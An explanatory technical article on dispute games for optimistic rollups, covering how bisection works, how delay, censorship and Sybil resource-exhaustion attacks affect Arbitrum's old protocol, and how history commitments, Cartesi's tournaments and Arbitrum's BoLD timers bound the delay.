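# Delay, griefing and resource-exhaustion attacks on dispute games

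## How a dispute game works and what an attacker can do to it

A dispute game is a way to find out which of several conflicting claims about a long computation is true when the referee, who has to decide, cannot run the computation. The parties narrow their disagreement move by move until one small step remains, and the referee checks that step. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, credit the basic method to a 2013 paper by Canetti and colleagues, who were considering a weak computer that hands work to stronger ones it does not trust. Today the main users are blockchains, where the referee is a program and billions of dollars can depend on its decision. An attacker with no true claim to defend can still do a lot of damage there by dragging the game out or making it too expensive for anyone else to play.

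### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the final state of a computation of 1,024 steps. They agree on the starting state, state 0, and on the rule that leads from each state to the next, but they make different claims about state 1,024. Because a state may be very large, each posts only its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no two different states share. The referee could settle the dispute by running all 1,024 steps, but suppose it has the capacity to run only one.

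Alice therefore posts her hash for the midpoint, state 512, and Bob compares it with his own. If the hashes match, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise it begins in the first. Suppose the two computations first differ at step 700. Alice and Bob agree about state 512, disagree about 768, agree about 640, and continue through 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. These ten midpoints narrow the dispute from 1,024 steps to one. Both accept state 699, but they disagree about state 700. One of them supplies the part of state 699 that the step needs, with a proof that it is consistent with the agreed hash. The referee runs the step and rejects the claim that does not match the result.

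This repeated halving is called bisection, and lying along the way does not defeat it. If Alice's final claim is false, posting a true midpoint leaves her defending a falsehood in the second half, while posting a false one leaves her defending a falsehood in the first half. Either way, both sides accept the start of the remaining stretch and dispute its end, and this remains true down to the last step. Doubling the computation adds only one more halving, so about a billion steps take thirty halvings. The method does need an opponent who computes correctly and keeps answering.

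### Why the game runs on a blockchain, and why withdrawals wait for it

On a blockchain, the referee is a smart contract, a program that every computer on the network runs for itself. This repetition makes each step expensive, so the contract can check one step but not a billion. The contract also keeps a public record of who moved when, and it can hold and confiscate money. The chain that hosts the referee is called the base layer and is usually Ethereum.

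Most of the disputes concern rollups, which are chains that execute transactions off the base layer and post claims about the results to it. The kind that relies on dispute games is called an optimistic rollup because it assumes that its transactions are valid and publishes no proof that they are, according to Ethereum's guide *Optimistic Rollups*. Users deposit money in a bridge, a base-layer contract that holds the funds while they trade on the rollup. When somebody withdraws, the bridge has to rely on a claim about the rollup's state to determine what that person owns, and a false claim could assign every deposit to an attacker.

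A payment on the base layer is hard to reverse, so the bridge pays only on a confirmed claim. *Specular* (Ye, Misra et al., 2022) describes a typical design in which each claim waits for a fixed time, often a week, during which anyone may post a contrary one. On Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, the wait is typically 6.4 days, according to its documentation. Some rollups are trying to shorten the wait with other kinds of proof. *Base Azul Adds ZK Proofs to Ethereum Withdrawal Design* (Brooks, 2026) reports that an upgrade to the rollup Base is meant to allow exits in roughly a day. Large sums are at risk, since Arbitrum, Base and Optimism together secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten et al., 2025).

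The referee does not look for errors on its own, so a false claim wins if nobody disputes it or if the challenger stops disputing it.

### What players pay, and how long they have

Anyone who posts a claim must lock up money as a bond, which they forfeit if the claim loses. Some games require bonds for later moves too. Every move also costs gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures and charges for work. Shoup helped design BoLD, the game that Arbitrum now uses, and estimated in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that fighting one false claim to the end in BoLD takes 13.3 million gas, covering 26 halvings and a final proof. At the prices assumed there, that is about 1.3 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or about $2,600. Players also pay to run the computation on their own machines.

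Dispute games need time limits because a losing player can stop moving. Each move could have a deadline, but it would have to be long enough that an honest player doesn't lose because of censorship, since an attacker may be able to keep honest moves off the base layer for a while. Designers therefore assume a limit on the total time an attacker can do this, called the censorship budget, which they usually set at about a week for Ethereum. If every move in the 1,024-step game had a one-week deadline, the ten midpoints and ten replies could take twenty weeks.

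A chess clock avoids this. Each side gets one allowance of time for the whole dispute, and its clock runs only while it is due to move. The allowance is the challenge period, and it has to cover two things:

challenge period = censorship budget + nominal delay

The nominal delay is the time that the honest moves take in one dispute when nobody censors them, including the time needed to compute each reply. On a rollup it usually comes to hours. With a censorship budget of seven days and a nominal delay of six hours, each side would get seven days and six hours, and one dispute could last at most twice that. (Usage varies. Nehab and colleagues set the challenge period equal to the censorship budget alone, and rollups use the same term for the time an undisputed claim must wait.)

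### Four ways to attack

The clock is there to absorb censorship, in which an attacker keeps honest transactions out of the base layer's blocks while its own go through. Berger and colleagues analyse one way to do this, which is to bribe the people who assemble the blocks. The attacker can spread the censorship over many moves. A forum post, *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, considers a dispute of about 70 moves, 35 of them by honest parties, with seven-day clocks. Delaying each honest move by about five hours would use up the honest clock, since 35 times five hours is a little over a week. If the attacker can censor for longer than the assumed budget, the honest side loses a dispute in which it made no mistake. The *Stage 1 update* from L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of rollups, states that funds can be lost as a result.

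Control over transaction ordering is a weaker power, and designers usually assume the attacker always has it. Honest moves still arrive, but when an attacker's transaction races an honest one, the attacker's lands first. This can determine who faces whom in a game that allows each player only one dispute at a time. It also lets the attacker copy an honest move, post the copy first and collect any reward attached to it.

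In a resource-exhaustion attack, the attacker posts many false claims, each under a separate identity (a Sybil), and keeps the honest side answering until it can no longer pay or compute. Nehab and colleagues list three resources that can run out: gas, computing capacity and money for bonds. Coutinho (2024), in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, points out that an attacker can invent the states behind a false claim without running the computation, while honest players must run it to answer the claim. Promising to refund the honest side afterwards does not remove the problem, because the refund comes only if the honest side lasts to the end.

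A delay attack postpones the result of a dispute without changing it. The standard description is *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, from Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The attacker follows the rules, but posts claims that are bound to lose and uses all the time the clocks allow. Unlike in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, moves keep arriving throughout, but no result is confirmed and no withdrawal goes out. The attacker accepts in advance that it will lose its bonds.

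Real attacks would probably mix these. Censorship lengthens a delay attack, and a delay attack that forces enough honest moves becomes an exhaustion attack.

### Spoilers and thieves

Griefing means accepting a loss in order to hurt somebody else. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* measures it with the griefing factor, which is the harm to the victim divided by the harm to the attacker. If Alice gives up $1 to cost Bob $2, the griefing factor is two. The paper lists stalling an Arbitrum dispute among its examples, and it suggests that some blockchain users will pay small sums to hurt others for social or ideological reasons. The resource ratio, also called the griefing ratio, instead divides what the attacker must spend by what the honest party must spend in reply, so a designer wants a low griefing factor and a high resource ratio.

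Shoup calculated the harm from pure delay in Dave, a dispute game designed at the rollup company Cartesi. A single false claim backed by the suggested bond of 3 ETH can add 1.75 days to the wait without any censorship. Shoup priced the harm as lost interest at 5% a year. Users would lose roughly 200 ETH in a bank run in which they tried to withdraw about 1 million ETH from Arbitrum's bridge, about 24 ETH on one large withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, and about 1.4 ETH at the average rate of withdrawals. Dividing each loss by the 3 ETH bond gives griefing factors of roughly 67, 8 and 0.5 (own calculation). Shoup's own protocol competes with Dave, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and the average case favours Dave. Whether a bond deters delay depends heavily on how much money is waiting, and lost interest leaves out harms that are harder to price, such as lost trust.

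A thief wants the referee to confirm a false claim so that the bridge releases the deposits. Bisection prevents this as long as an honest party answers every move in time, so the thief can succeed only if that party misses a deadline because it is censored or has run out of a resource it needs.

Bonds deter spoilers and thieves very differently. For a spoiler, a bond is roughly the price of causing a delay, and a designer can try to set it above the harm that the delay does. A thief weighs the bond against everything in the bridge. If the bridge holds $1 billion and an attack costs $10 million, the attack is profitable on average when its chance of success is above 1% (own calculation). Coutinho, who works on Cartesi's games, argues that a thief should be willing to spend close to the whole locked value, that several attackers could pool their money through a smart contract, and that defenders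 gain none of the locked value by winning. The last point seems slightly overstated, because depositors stand to lose their own money and so have a reason to pay for a defence. But each depositor would rather somebody else paid, and a designer cannot count on them to organise within a week.

The referee cannot tell a spoiler from a thief, because both open with a false claim and a bond. The honest side therefore has to answer every such claim as if it came from a thief.

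### What one honest participant can afford

Rollups often advertise that one honest participant is enough to keep them safe. More precisely, Ye and colleagues state that an invalid claim will fail as long as one honest party exists, stays online and follows the protocol faithfully. Following the protocol costs money, so an honest party can still lose if it runs out of funds. Suppose the honest side must answer all false claims at once, at Shoup's estimate of 1.3 ETH each, and a lone defender has 20 ETH left after posting its own bond. The defender can answer fifteen false claims, so a sixteenth would go unanswered and win (own calculation).

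Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, a talk comparing the games of Arbitrum, Cartesi and Optimism, makes the same objection to the single-challenger assumption: attackers can try to outlast the defenders economically. Nehab and colleagues respond by redefining "one honest player" as a quantity of resources rather than a person. That seems right, and it lets a designer check whether one honest participant with stated amounts of money and hardware defeats any attacker with a stated budget.

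### Four questions to ask of any game

Offchain Labs proposes six questions for judging a protocol. Some are entry conditions, such as whether a central operator can halt everything by stopping work, and whether a single honest participant can force progress eventually. For a game that passes those, four quantities matter most:

- the longest delay that an attacker with a given budget can cause
- the total cost to the honest party of seeing the dispute through, in gas, computation and bonds
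- the honest party's peak load, meaning the most work and money it must have available at one moment
- the price of entry, which is what a newcomer needs in order to post and defend a true claim at all

A designer needs all four, because improving one often worsens another. Suppose an attacker posts 100 false claims and lets a one-week clock run out on each. If the honest party has to answer them one after another, the dispute lasts about a hundred weeks, but the honest party needs only one computer and a little cash. If it answers them all at once, the dispute ends in about a week, or two with censorship. The total cost is roughly the same, but the peak load is a hundred times higher, so a defender who could have handled the claims one at a time may lose.

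The designer could instead raise the bond until nobody can afford 100 false claims. That shortens the delay and reduces the load, but every honest newcomer must also post the larger bond. Nehab and colleagues object to high bonds because such bonds exclude honest players of modest means along with the Sybils.

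## Delay attacks on one-at-a-time disputes, and why claims now commit to the whole computation

The choice between fighting false claims one at a time and fighting them all at once is older than rollups. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) faced it in *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers*, where a client hands work to more than two servers. According to Nehab and colleagues, the paper offered two arrangements. The players can go through a sequence of rounds, each of which eliminates one dishonest player, or every player can fight every player with a conflicting claim at the same time, so that one round is enough.

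Either arrangement works for a client who chose the servers and knows how many there are. On a blockchain, an attacker can keep adding Sybils until it runs out of money, and nothing else limits the delay in the first arrangement or the honest side's costs in the second. One solution is to restrict who may play, as Arbitrum did until 2025.

### Arbitrum's first two protocols

Ed Felten, co-founder and chief scientist of Offchain Labs, recounts the history in the company's post on delay attacks. In Arbitrum's 2018 academic design, anyone with a bond could make a claim but had to defend it against each challenger in turn. Each needed a separate turn because any challenger might be the claimant's accomplice and lose on purpose. If the claimant lost even once, the contract threw out the claim and went back to the state before it. An attacker could therefore keep posting false claims, losing a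 bond each time, and prevent the chain from ever confirming anything.

The protocol that Arbitrum ran from 2020 lets rival claims coexist as branches. For one challenge period after somebody posts a claim, others can post rivals to it or put their own bond behind it. Two parties who back rival claims can then enter a challenge, which is a bisection with chess clocks. The loser forfeits its bond and leaves the dispute. After the deadline, the contract discards any claim with no backers left and confirms the one that survives. An honest party can always force a result, since no new opponents can enter after the deadline and the existing ones drop out as they lose.

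That leaves open how many challenges a party may fight at once. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers using a slightly generalised version of the protocol, which it calls Arbitrum Classic. Suppose there are M honest parties and N corrupt ones.

Under full concurrency, any number of disputes can run at once. Each of the M honest parties challenges each of the N parties behind a false claim, which makes M × N challenges, or 100 if there are ten of each. Honest parties cannot tell who else is honest, so each has to post its own bond. The forfeited bonds may not cover the honest parties' gas, because each one may have to be split M ways. The designers could require another bond in every challenge to pay the winner's gas, but honest parties would then need even more money up front.

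Under partial concurrency, each party fights one challenge at a time, although different pairs can fight simultaneously. The honest side still posts M bonds but fights only N challenges. Arbitrum deployed this version, which uses much less gas but allows a severe delay attack.

### Ten bonds, twenty weeks

Suppose the challenge period is one week and the attacker has ten bonds. One of the attacker's identities, Mallory, backs a false claim. The other nine, Mallory's confederates, back the true claim alongside Alice, who is honest.

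Alice wants to challenge Mallory immediately, but the attacker controls the order of transactions and puts a confederate's challenge first. Mallory can face only one challenger at a time, so Alice has to wait. She cannot challenge the confederates, because they back the same claim as she does. Mallory uses up almost all of her week in the sham dispute, then the confederate uses up all of his and loses. The attacker has delayed Alice by two weeks and lost one bond.

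The second confederate's challenge also arrives before Alice's, and so do the other seven. The nine disputes take eighteen weeks in total. Alice then faces Mallory, who runs down her own clock for a week, and censorship and Alice's own moves can take up to another week. Mallory loses in week 20, and the contract can confirm the true claim.

An attacker with N bonds can generally cause a delay of about 2N challenge periods. Felten's earlier estimate was roughly N periods, although he noted that each confederate might use up one or two. A designer should plan for 2N, because both players in a sham challenge work for the attacker and can each use all their allotted time.

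Censorship adds very little to this delay. Without any, the example still takes nineteen weeks and a few hours (own calculation), because the attacker uses up the time that the clocks allow for censorship.

More honest parties don't help either. Mallory is their only opponent and is always in a dispute already, so they only add to the bonds that honest parties post. Faster bisection helps little, because it shortens only the nominal delay, and the clock still includes the censorship budget. The deployed protocol already split the disputed stretch into more than two pieces at a time and had the parties take turns splitting it, so that every move narrowed the dispute.

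For the attacker to lose as much as the depositors, each bond would have to be about 1,900 ETH (own calculation). Each extra bond delays the result by two more weeks, and in the bank run that Shoup assumed for Dave, two weeks of lost interest would cost depositors about that much. The required bond is therefore the same however many bonds the attacker uses, and every honest party would have to post the same amount. Arbitrum already had bonds that losers forfeit, and an attacker could still cause a delay of roughly N periods or more by giving up N bonds. This answers a reader of *Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a forum post that presents Cartesi's answer to the problem, who replied that Truebit, an older verification project, had solved it with such bonds in 2018.

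As a further defence, Arbitrum's documentation at the time described raising the required bond exponentially while the chain was failing to confirm claims. A reader of Felten's post objected that honest parties would need more money too, and Felten replied that they tend to stake early, so late increases mostly hurt attackers. That seems right for repeated attacks, but raising the bond would have done little against the attack above, because the confederates have to post their bonds before the staking deadline and the increase appears to begin only when a deadline has passed without a result.

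### A list of permitted validators

Offchain Labs therefore limited participation to a list of permitted validators, who check the chain and may post or challenge claims. Alvarez and colleagues describe the list as more than ten parties with well-known reputations. The delay attack needs a supply of disposable identities, and an attacker cannot create well-known companies to use as those identities.

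Anyone not on the list could run the whole computation and see that a claim was false, but could not challenge it. Blockworks' *Offchain Labs makes BoLD moves with new permissionless validation protocol* described users as at the mercy of a limited set of validators. The one-honest-participant guarantee still held in a sense, but the honest participant had to be one of about a dozen parties that somebody else had chosen.

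Offchain Labs called the list temporary, and Felten promised a new protocol in which attackers could cause no more than one challenge period of delay, however many bonds they posted. That protocol became BoLD, which went live for Arbitrum on Ethereum on February 12, 2025, according to Berger and colleagues. Anyone who knows the correct state can now challenge a false claim, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD*.

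### How to lose with a true claim

Although the confederates all backed the true claim, they could lose by letting their clocks run out. They could also move promptly at every turn and still lose on a step that the referee checked correctly.

In the original protocol, a claim committed only to the final state. Suppose a confederate posts the correct hash for state 1,024 of the earlier 1,024-step computation. When asked for the midpoint, he posts a made-up hash for state 512, and Mallory disputes the first half. The confederate now has to defend a path from state 0 to a state that the computation never reaches, so some step must fail. When bisection finds that step, the referee runs it and rules against him.

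Coutinho describes this as exposing liars but not lies. The ruling is correct, since the confederate did post a false hash, but the referee learns nothing from it about state 1,024.

This explains most of what was awkward about the old protocol. The contract could not reject a claim just because one of its defenders had lost. If it did, an attacker could defend the true claim badly and leave a false one as the only survivor. The contract therefore had to tie every claim to a particular player, and honest players could not rely on anyone else's defence. It also could not safely make the attacker's identities dispute each other to reduce their number, which Nehab and colleagues call a natural first idea, because one of those identities may be holding the true claim and planning to lose.

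### A history commitment over four states

The fix is to make players commit to the whole computation at the start. They do this with a history commitment (Cartesi calls it a computation hash), which is a single hash that fixes every intermediate state. It is the root of a Merkle tree, built by hashing pairs of hashes together until one is left.

Take a computation of four steps. Everyone agrees on state 0, so it stays out of the tree. Let h1, h2, h3 and h4 be the hashes of the four states that follow, and let H(a, b) be the hash of a and b joined together:

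- L = H(h1, h2)
- R = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(L, R)

Alice posts the root as her claim. To show which final state it contains, she also posts h4 together with h3 and L. Anyone can hash h3 with h4 to get R, then hash L with R and check that the result is the root.

Bob made a mistake at step 3, so his last two hashes are different. Call them b3 and b4. His left half is the same as Alice's, but his right half is R′ = H(b3, b4), and that gives him a different root. The dispute takes two bisections:

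1. Alice opens her root into L and R, and Bob opens his into L and R′. The contract hashes each pair and checks that it gives the root that the player posted. The left halves match, so the disagreement begins in the right half.
2. Alice opens R into h3 and h4, and Bob opens R′ into b3 and b4. The contract checks these in the same way. Since h3 and b3 differ, the players agree on state 2 and disagree on state 3.

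One of them then supplies the part of state 2 that step 3 needs, with a proof that h2 belongs under L. The referee runs step 3, gets a state whose hash is h3, and rejects Bob's claim.

Suppose one of Mallory's confederates tries to lose on Alice's behalf by posting a false left half at the first bisection. The contract will accept it only if he can also find a right half such that the two hash to Alice's root. That would be a collision, two different inputs with the same hash, and a good hash function makes collisions infeasible to find. He can therefore prove only L and R, the halves Alice would have posted. The same is true at every level of the tree. If he instead starts with a history that has the right final state and a false middle, he gets a different root, which is another false claim.

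The attacker can still do nothing and hope that the clock runs out. But the contract no longer needs to check who moves for a claim, so Alice or anyone else can move for him. If he makes the first few moves correctly to gain control of the defence and then stops, the honest side continues from where he left off. He can't use his power to get transactions in first for sabotage either, because any transaction he gets in has to contain the correct move.

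Strangers can therefore defend a claim together without trusting each other, and the true claim needs only one bond. With ten honest and ten corrupt parties, the old protocol under full concurrency required ten honest bonds and up to 100 challenges. With history commitments, the honest side needs one bond and at most ten challenges (own calculation). Alvarez and colleagues note that adding history commitments to the fully concurrent version of Arbitrum Classic would be enough to end any dispute within two challenge periods, at a gas cost proportional to the number of false claims.

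Now that claims commit to the whole computation, confederates no longer help the attacker, who has to put every bond behind a different false claim. The attacker can still make a great many false claims. BoLD handles them all at once, and Cartesi's protocols put them through a tournament.

### The replies to Felten

Cartesi's researchers, who had just published their own design, replied to Felten's December 2022 post. They said that an honest party with funds of about log(x) could defeat attackers with funds of x. When Felten asked about the worst delay, they answered that x false claims could delay a result by the challenge period times log(x), because each round of the tournament eliminates a fixed share of the claims. Delay attacks on this design are still possible, but they become exponentially more expensive as the delay grows, which is a great improvement on a fixed price per week.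 *Delay Attacks on Rollups* therefore overstates the result when it says that the design makes them "impossible".

Felten also disputed how new the idea was. He wrote that Canetti and colleagues had proposed in 2011 to hash the sequence of states into a tree, and that the idea was too slow in practice because the machine would have to hash its state after every instruction. Cartesi's researchers answered that the protocol closest to theirs in the 2011 paper uses a tree to hash one state of the machine, not all the states in a computation. They added that if anyone could join that protocol, an attacker with x funds could force honest parties to spend x funds and cause a delay proportional to x. Alvarez and colleagues later wrote that the teams behind BoLD and Cartesi's protocol developed the technique independently.

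Kleros, a project that builds blockchain applications, drafted a design that doesn't use history commitments. It matches one player against many, and rematches the many in smaller games when their answers conflict. Players can still lie about intermediate states, and the number of periods grows with the cube of log(x). So a design can avoid a delay proportional to the number of false claims without history commitments, but Kleros acknowledged that its draft scales worse than Cartesi's design.

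### The price of hashing every state

Felten's practical objection was correct, and it has affected every design since. The four-step example needed four state hashes. Alvarez and colleagues use the example of a computation with 2^55 steps, or about 36 million billion. Running one instruction takes very little computation, but updating the hash of the machine's whole state takes several orders of magnitude more, according to Nehab and colleagues.

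*Generalized History Commitment Backend*, a technical note on BoLD's software, reports that a modern MacBook Pro takes about five minutes to compute and collect 2,048 state hashes for one block. At that rate, 2^55 hashes would take about 167 million years. Cartesi's researchers had suggested spreading the hashing over many processors. That works well for smaller computations, but finishing this one in a day would take about 61 billion laptops (own calculations).

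Players can first commit to only some of the states and fill in the gaps only where there is a dispute. In an example from Alvarez and colleagues, players first commit to one state in every 2^25, which leaves 2^30 states. Thirty halvings narrow the dispute to one block of 2^25 steps, where the players agree on the state at the start and disagree on the state at the end. The referee cannot run all 33.6 million steps in the block, so the players make new history commitments that cover every step in it. Another 25 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step, which the referee checks.

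| Commitment | State hashes | Steps between hashes | Halvings | Hashing time at the laptop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computation, every step | 2^55 | 1 | 55 | 167 million years |
| Coarse level | 2^30 | 2^25 | 30 | 5 years |
| Fine level, inside one block | 2^25 | 1 | 25 | 57 days |

(The times are own calculations, and they count as though every state needed a fresh hash. Real computations usually stop well before the limit, and the protocol pads the rest by repeating the final state.)

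The number of halvings is still 55, but the number of hashes falls by a factor of about 32 million. 57 days is still far too long, because the honest party has to produce the fine commitment while a clock of about a week is running. The players can do the coarse hashing before any dispute begins, but they don't know which block to hash finely until the coarse dispute ends. With three equal levels, of 18, 18 and 19 halvings, the longest hashing job would take about 21 hours at the same rate (own calculation). Alvarez and colleagues also found that three levels reduced the work to a reasonable amount. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* shows that the deployed version goes from blocks to big steps to small steps. A top-level claim commits only to the state after each block, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *bold reimbursing challenge bonds*. Shoup estimates that each claim covers about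 an hour and fewer than 15,000 blocks.

Dividing a dispute into levels partly undoes the benefit of history commitments, because a coarse commitment fixes only the states at the two ends of each block. An attacker can take the true coarse claim, post a false history of the inside of the disputed block (a false fine claim), and lose with it, which repeats the confederates' trick one level down. The contract cannot reject the coarse claim because of that loss, and the honest side must be able to post its own fine claim. Players must also post a bond at each level, or the attacker could create false fine claims almost for free. In BoLD, these extra bonds can force the honest side to spend in proportion to what the attacker spends.

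Levels can add delay too. If each level had its own full set of clocks, a dispute with three levels would take three times as long. BoLD avoids this by carrying time over from one level to the next. In Cartesi's original tournament, the delays multiply across levels. Felten pointed out that an attacker with x claims could split them into √x teams of √x, so that each round of the main tournament would contain a whole tournament. The delay would be log²(x)/4 challenge periods. With 256 claims and logarithms to base 2, that is 16 periods, compared with 8 for a single level (own calculation). Cartesi's researchers agreed with the analysis and advised designers to weigh the delay against the saving in hashing.

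Dave, Cartesi's later design, returns to a single level by making each step cover many instructions, and the players hash the state only once per step. The referee cannot run a step that large, so at the end of the bisection it checks a validity proof, a cryptographic proof that the step was done correctly. Players don't have to make these proofs to prepare a claim, and the honest party needs only one per match. Coutinho estimated that this raises the hardware an honest player needs from a laptop to a laptop with a graphics processor.

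## Settling all claims at once: Arbitrum BoLD

BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) limits how long a dispute can hold up withdrawals, however many false claims an attacker posts. Simultaneous one-on-one disputes with history commitments would also achieve this, but Alvarez and colleagues instead put all the claims into one graph, without pairing them or using chess clocks. The contract measures how long each part of each claim has stood without anyone contradicting it.

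### The protocol graph

Each node in the graph is a claim about one stretch of the computation. It holds one hash that commits to the history before the stretch and another that commits to the states within it. A node that covers the whole computation is a root, and anyone who posts a root must back it with a bond.

Two nodes are rivals if they cover the same stretch and start from the same history but disagree about the states within the stretch. Players can work only on a node that has a rival, so nobody has to defend a claim that nobody disputes. They have two moves:

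- **Bisection** splits a node into a left half and a right half. The contract checks that the hashes of the two halves combine into the hash of the parent.
- **A one-step proof** settles a node that covers a single step. The contract runs the step and, if the result matches the claim, adds a proof node underneath.

When players bisect two rival nodes, exactly one pair of halves is in dispute. If the left halves differ, they are rivals, and the right halves are not, because they start from different histories. If the left halves match, they are the same node, and the right halves are rivals. A false root can therefore lead the honest side down only one line of disputed nodes.

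The contract stores identical nodes once. If a false claim is correct for the first half of the computation, its left half is the same node as the true claim's, and it doesn't matter who posted that node.

### Timers

The honest side could settle any dispute by bisecting its whole claim and proving every step, but this would cost far too much. BoLD uses time as evidence instead. An honest party will contradict a false claim as soon as it can, so a claim that has stood for days without a rival is probably either true or irrelevant to the result.

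Each node has a local timer that starts when the node appears and stops for good when its first rival appears. If the rival was there already, the timer never starts. A proof node counts as having unlimited time. The contract combines the timers from the bottom of the graph upwards:

total for a node = its local timer + the smallest total among its children

A node without children has only its local timer. The rule takes the smallest total because a claim about a stretch is true only if both of its halves are true. The first root whose total reaches the confirmation threshold, T, wins. (If two roots reach it at the same moment, neither wins.)

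The honest party posts the true root and follows every path down from it. Whenever a path ends in a node with a rival and the timers along that path add up to less than T, it bisects or proves that node. It can ignore everything else in the graph.

### Three claims in March

This example uses the four-step computation from the previous section, with T set to seven days. Alice is honest. Bob's claim goes wrong at state 3 and Mallory's at state 2. Bob and Mallory move as soon as they can, while each of Alice's replies takes a day to arrive. That is much slower than normal, but it keeps the timers in whole days.

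- **1 March:** Alice posts the true root, and its timer starts.
- **3 March:** Bob posts his root, which stops Alice's at two days. He bisects it immediately. His left half (states 1 and 2) is correct and his right half (states 3 and 4) is false, but neither has a rival yet, so both timers start.
- **4 March:** Alice bisects her root. Her left half is the node that Bob has already created. Her right half is a rival to his and stops it at one day. Bob bisects his right half into two single states.
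- **5 March:** Alice bisects her right half. Her state 3 stops Bob's state 3 at one day. Her state 4 has no rival, because Bob's state 4 follows a different history, so its timer starts.
- **6 March:** Alice proves state 3. Mallory posts her root, bisects it, and bisects its false left half too. The correct left half now has a rival and stops at three days. State 1, which Mallory has right, starts its timer.
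- **7 March:** Alice bisects the correct left half. Her state 2 stops Mallory's state 2 at one day.
- **8 March:** Alice proves state 2.

By 10 March, the timers along the four lines from Alice's root are as follows:

| Line from Alice's root | Root | Half | Single state | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half, state 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Left half, state 2 | 2 | 3 | proved | unlimited |
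| Right half, state 3 | 2 | 0 | proved | unlimited |
| Right half, state 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The smallest total is seven days, so Alice's claim wins on 10 March. Bob's root is stuck at two days, one from his right half and one from his false state 3, which he can't prove. Mallory's root is stuck at one day.

The dispute took nine days, which is T plus the two days that did not count for the right half while Alice's replies to Bob were on their way. Mallory's claim forced Alice to make two more moves but added no time, because those moves concerned the left half and she made them while the right half was still accumulating its seven days.

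### Why more false claims do not add time

Suppose the computation has 2^k steps. The longest line in the graph then takes k + 2 moves, which are one to post the root, k bisections and one proof. The nominal delay here is the time for those moves, one after another. Alvarez and colleagues proved that the true root wins no later than

T + censorship budget + nominal delay

provided that T is greater than the censorship budget plus the nominal delay. If T is only slightly greater, the limit is about two challenge periods. The number of false claims does not appear in it.

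The proof follows a single line down from the true root. At any moment, either a timer on that line is running, or the last node on it has a rival and an honest reply is on its way. The wait for a reply consists only of the normal time a move takes and any delay from the attacker's censorship. The total normal time is limited because the line has at most k + 2 moves, and the total censorship is limited by assumption. The rest of the time counts towards T, so the line must reach T before the limit.

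The same argument applies to every line. A thousand false claims create more lines, but the honest side replies on all of them in parallel, and an hour of censorship delays them all by the same hour. Posting false claims late doesn't help the attacker much either. Each new rival can stop a timer, but the honest reply moves the line one level further down, and there are only k levels.

A false root must also be unable to reach T first. Each node in a line of true nodes has a false rival at the same level, and these rivals form a second line. At most one timer across the two lines can run at any moment. By the time limit, the true line has accumulated at least T, so the false line has at most the remaining time. This is the censorship budget plus the nominal delay, which is less than T.

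In the attack on Arbitrum's old protocol, ten bonds were enough to cause a delay of twenty weeks. Against BoLD, they can cause at most about one extra week of delay, and only if the attacker censors honest moves for most of that week. Without censorship, the true claim is late only by the nominal delay, which is usually hours. Arbitrum's guide for chain operators likewise says that an attacker can add a whole extra period if it can censor honest moves.

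Arbitrum explains the two-week limit differently, as the result of a dispute opened in the last second of a seven-day window. Under the timer rules, the effect of such a late dispute depends on which claim comes last. If the true claim has stood alone for almost seven days, it keeps that time, and a last-second rival delays it by only a few hours. If a false claim has stood alone that long instead, the true claim starts from zero, and the false one needs only a little more unanswered time to win. A defender who waits until the last hour to object could therefore lose before its first few replies arrive. The two-week limit assumes that the honest party tries to post its claim at the start.

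The condition on T can also fail because moves are slow. Some Arbitrum chains settle on another rollup instead of on Ethereum, and if the operator that orders transactions there censors a move, its sender may have to wait 24 hours to force it through. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the example of a challenge with 50 moves in sequence, which would take 50 days. Censoring only the honest side seems worse, because if the operator lets the attacker's moves through and holds up each honest reply for a day, a false claim would gain a day per reply and reach a 6.4-day threshold at the seventh (own calculation). Offchain Labs added a feature that shortens the 24-hour wait after repeated delays, but Arbitrum ships it to new chains switched off.

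### Reading the timers costs moves too

A contract can't update thousands of timers every few seconds, so BoLD's contract records only when each node appeared and when it first had a rival. Once the honest party sees that every line has reached T, it sends update moves that make the contract calculate the totals, from the bottom of the graph up to the root. The stored totals may be out of date, but they are never too high, so a false claim can't win through a missing update.

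These updates add at most k + 1 moves to the nominal delay, and T must be long enough to cover them. They also cost gas.

### How several levels share one clock

The graph described so far works only if players can hash every state of the computation. The version that Alvarez and colleagues built for Arbitrum splits the work into three levels. A top-level claim covers up to 2^26 blocks, a disputed block contains up to 2^19 big steps, and a big step contains 2^23 small steps, each a single instruction.

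When bisection reaches a single block, players move to the next level by posting refinement nodes. Each refinement node gives a history of the states within the block and requires its own bond. The contract checks that the last state in this history matches the end of the block in the higher-level claim. It cannot check the states in between, so it must accept any number of different histories for the same block.

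The timer rule changes at this point:

total for a disputed block = its local timer + the largest total among its refinement nodes

A bisected node needs both of its halves to be true, but a claim about a block needs only one correct history to support it. The contract therefore uses the largest total among the histories under a block. If it used the smallest, an attacker could delay a true block by posting a false history under it. With the largest, a false history can only help a true block. If the false history gathers five days and the correct one gathers four, the block gets credit for five, which is harmless because the claim about the block is true. Alvarez and colleagues call such false nodes "frenemies". They make it harder to decide later whose bonds to refund.

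If a block is false, every history the contract accepts for it must end in the wrong state. Each of these histories is therefore a rival of the correct one, and the honest side can stop their timers by posting the correct history.

The totals carry through from the lowest level to the root, so a claim keeps the days it gathered at the block level. Each extra level adds only one move to the longest line. Arbitrum's three levels have 68 halvings in total, so the longest line has 72 moves, compared with 70 if a single level covered the same computation (own calculation).

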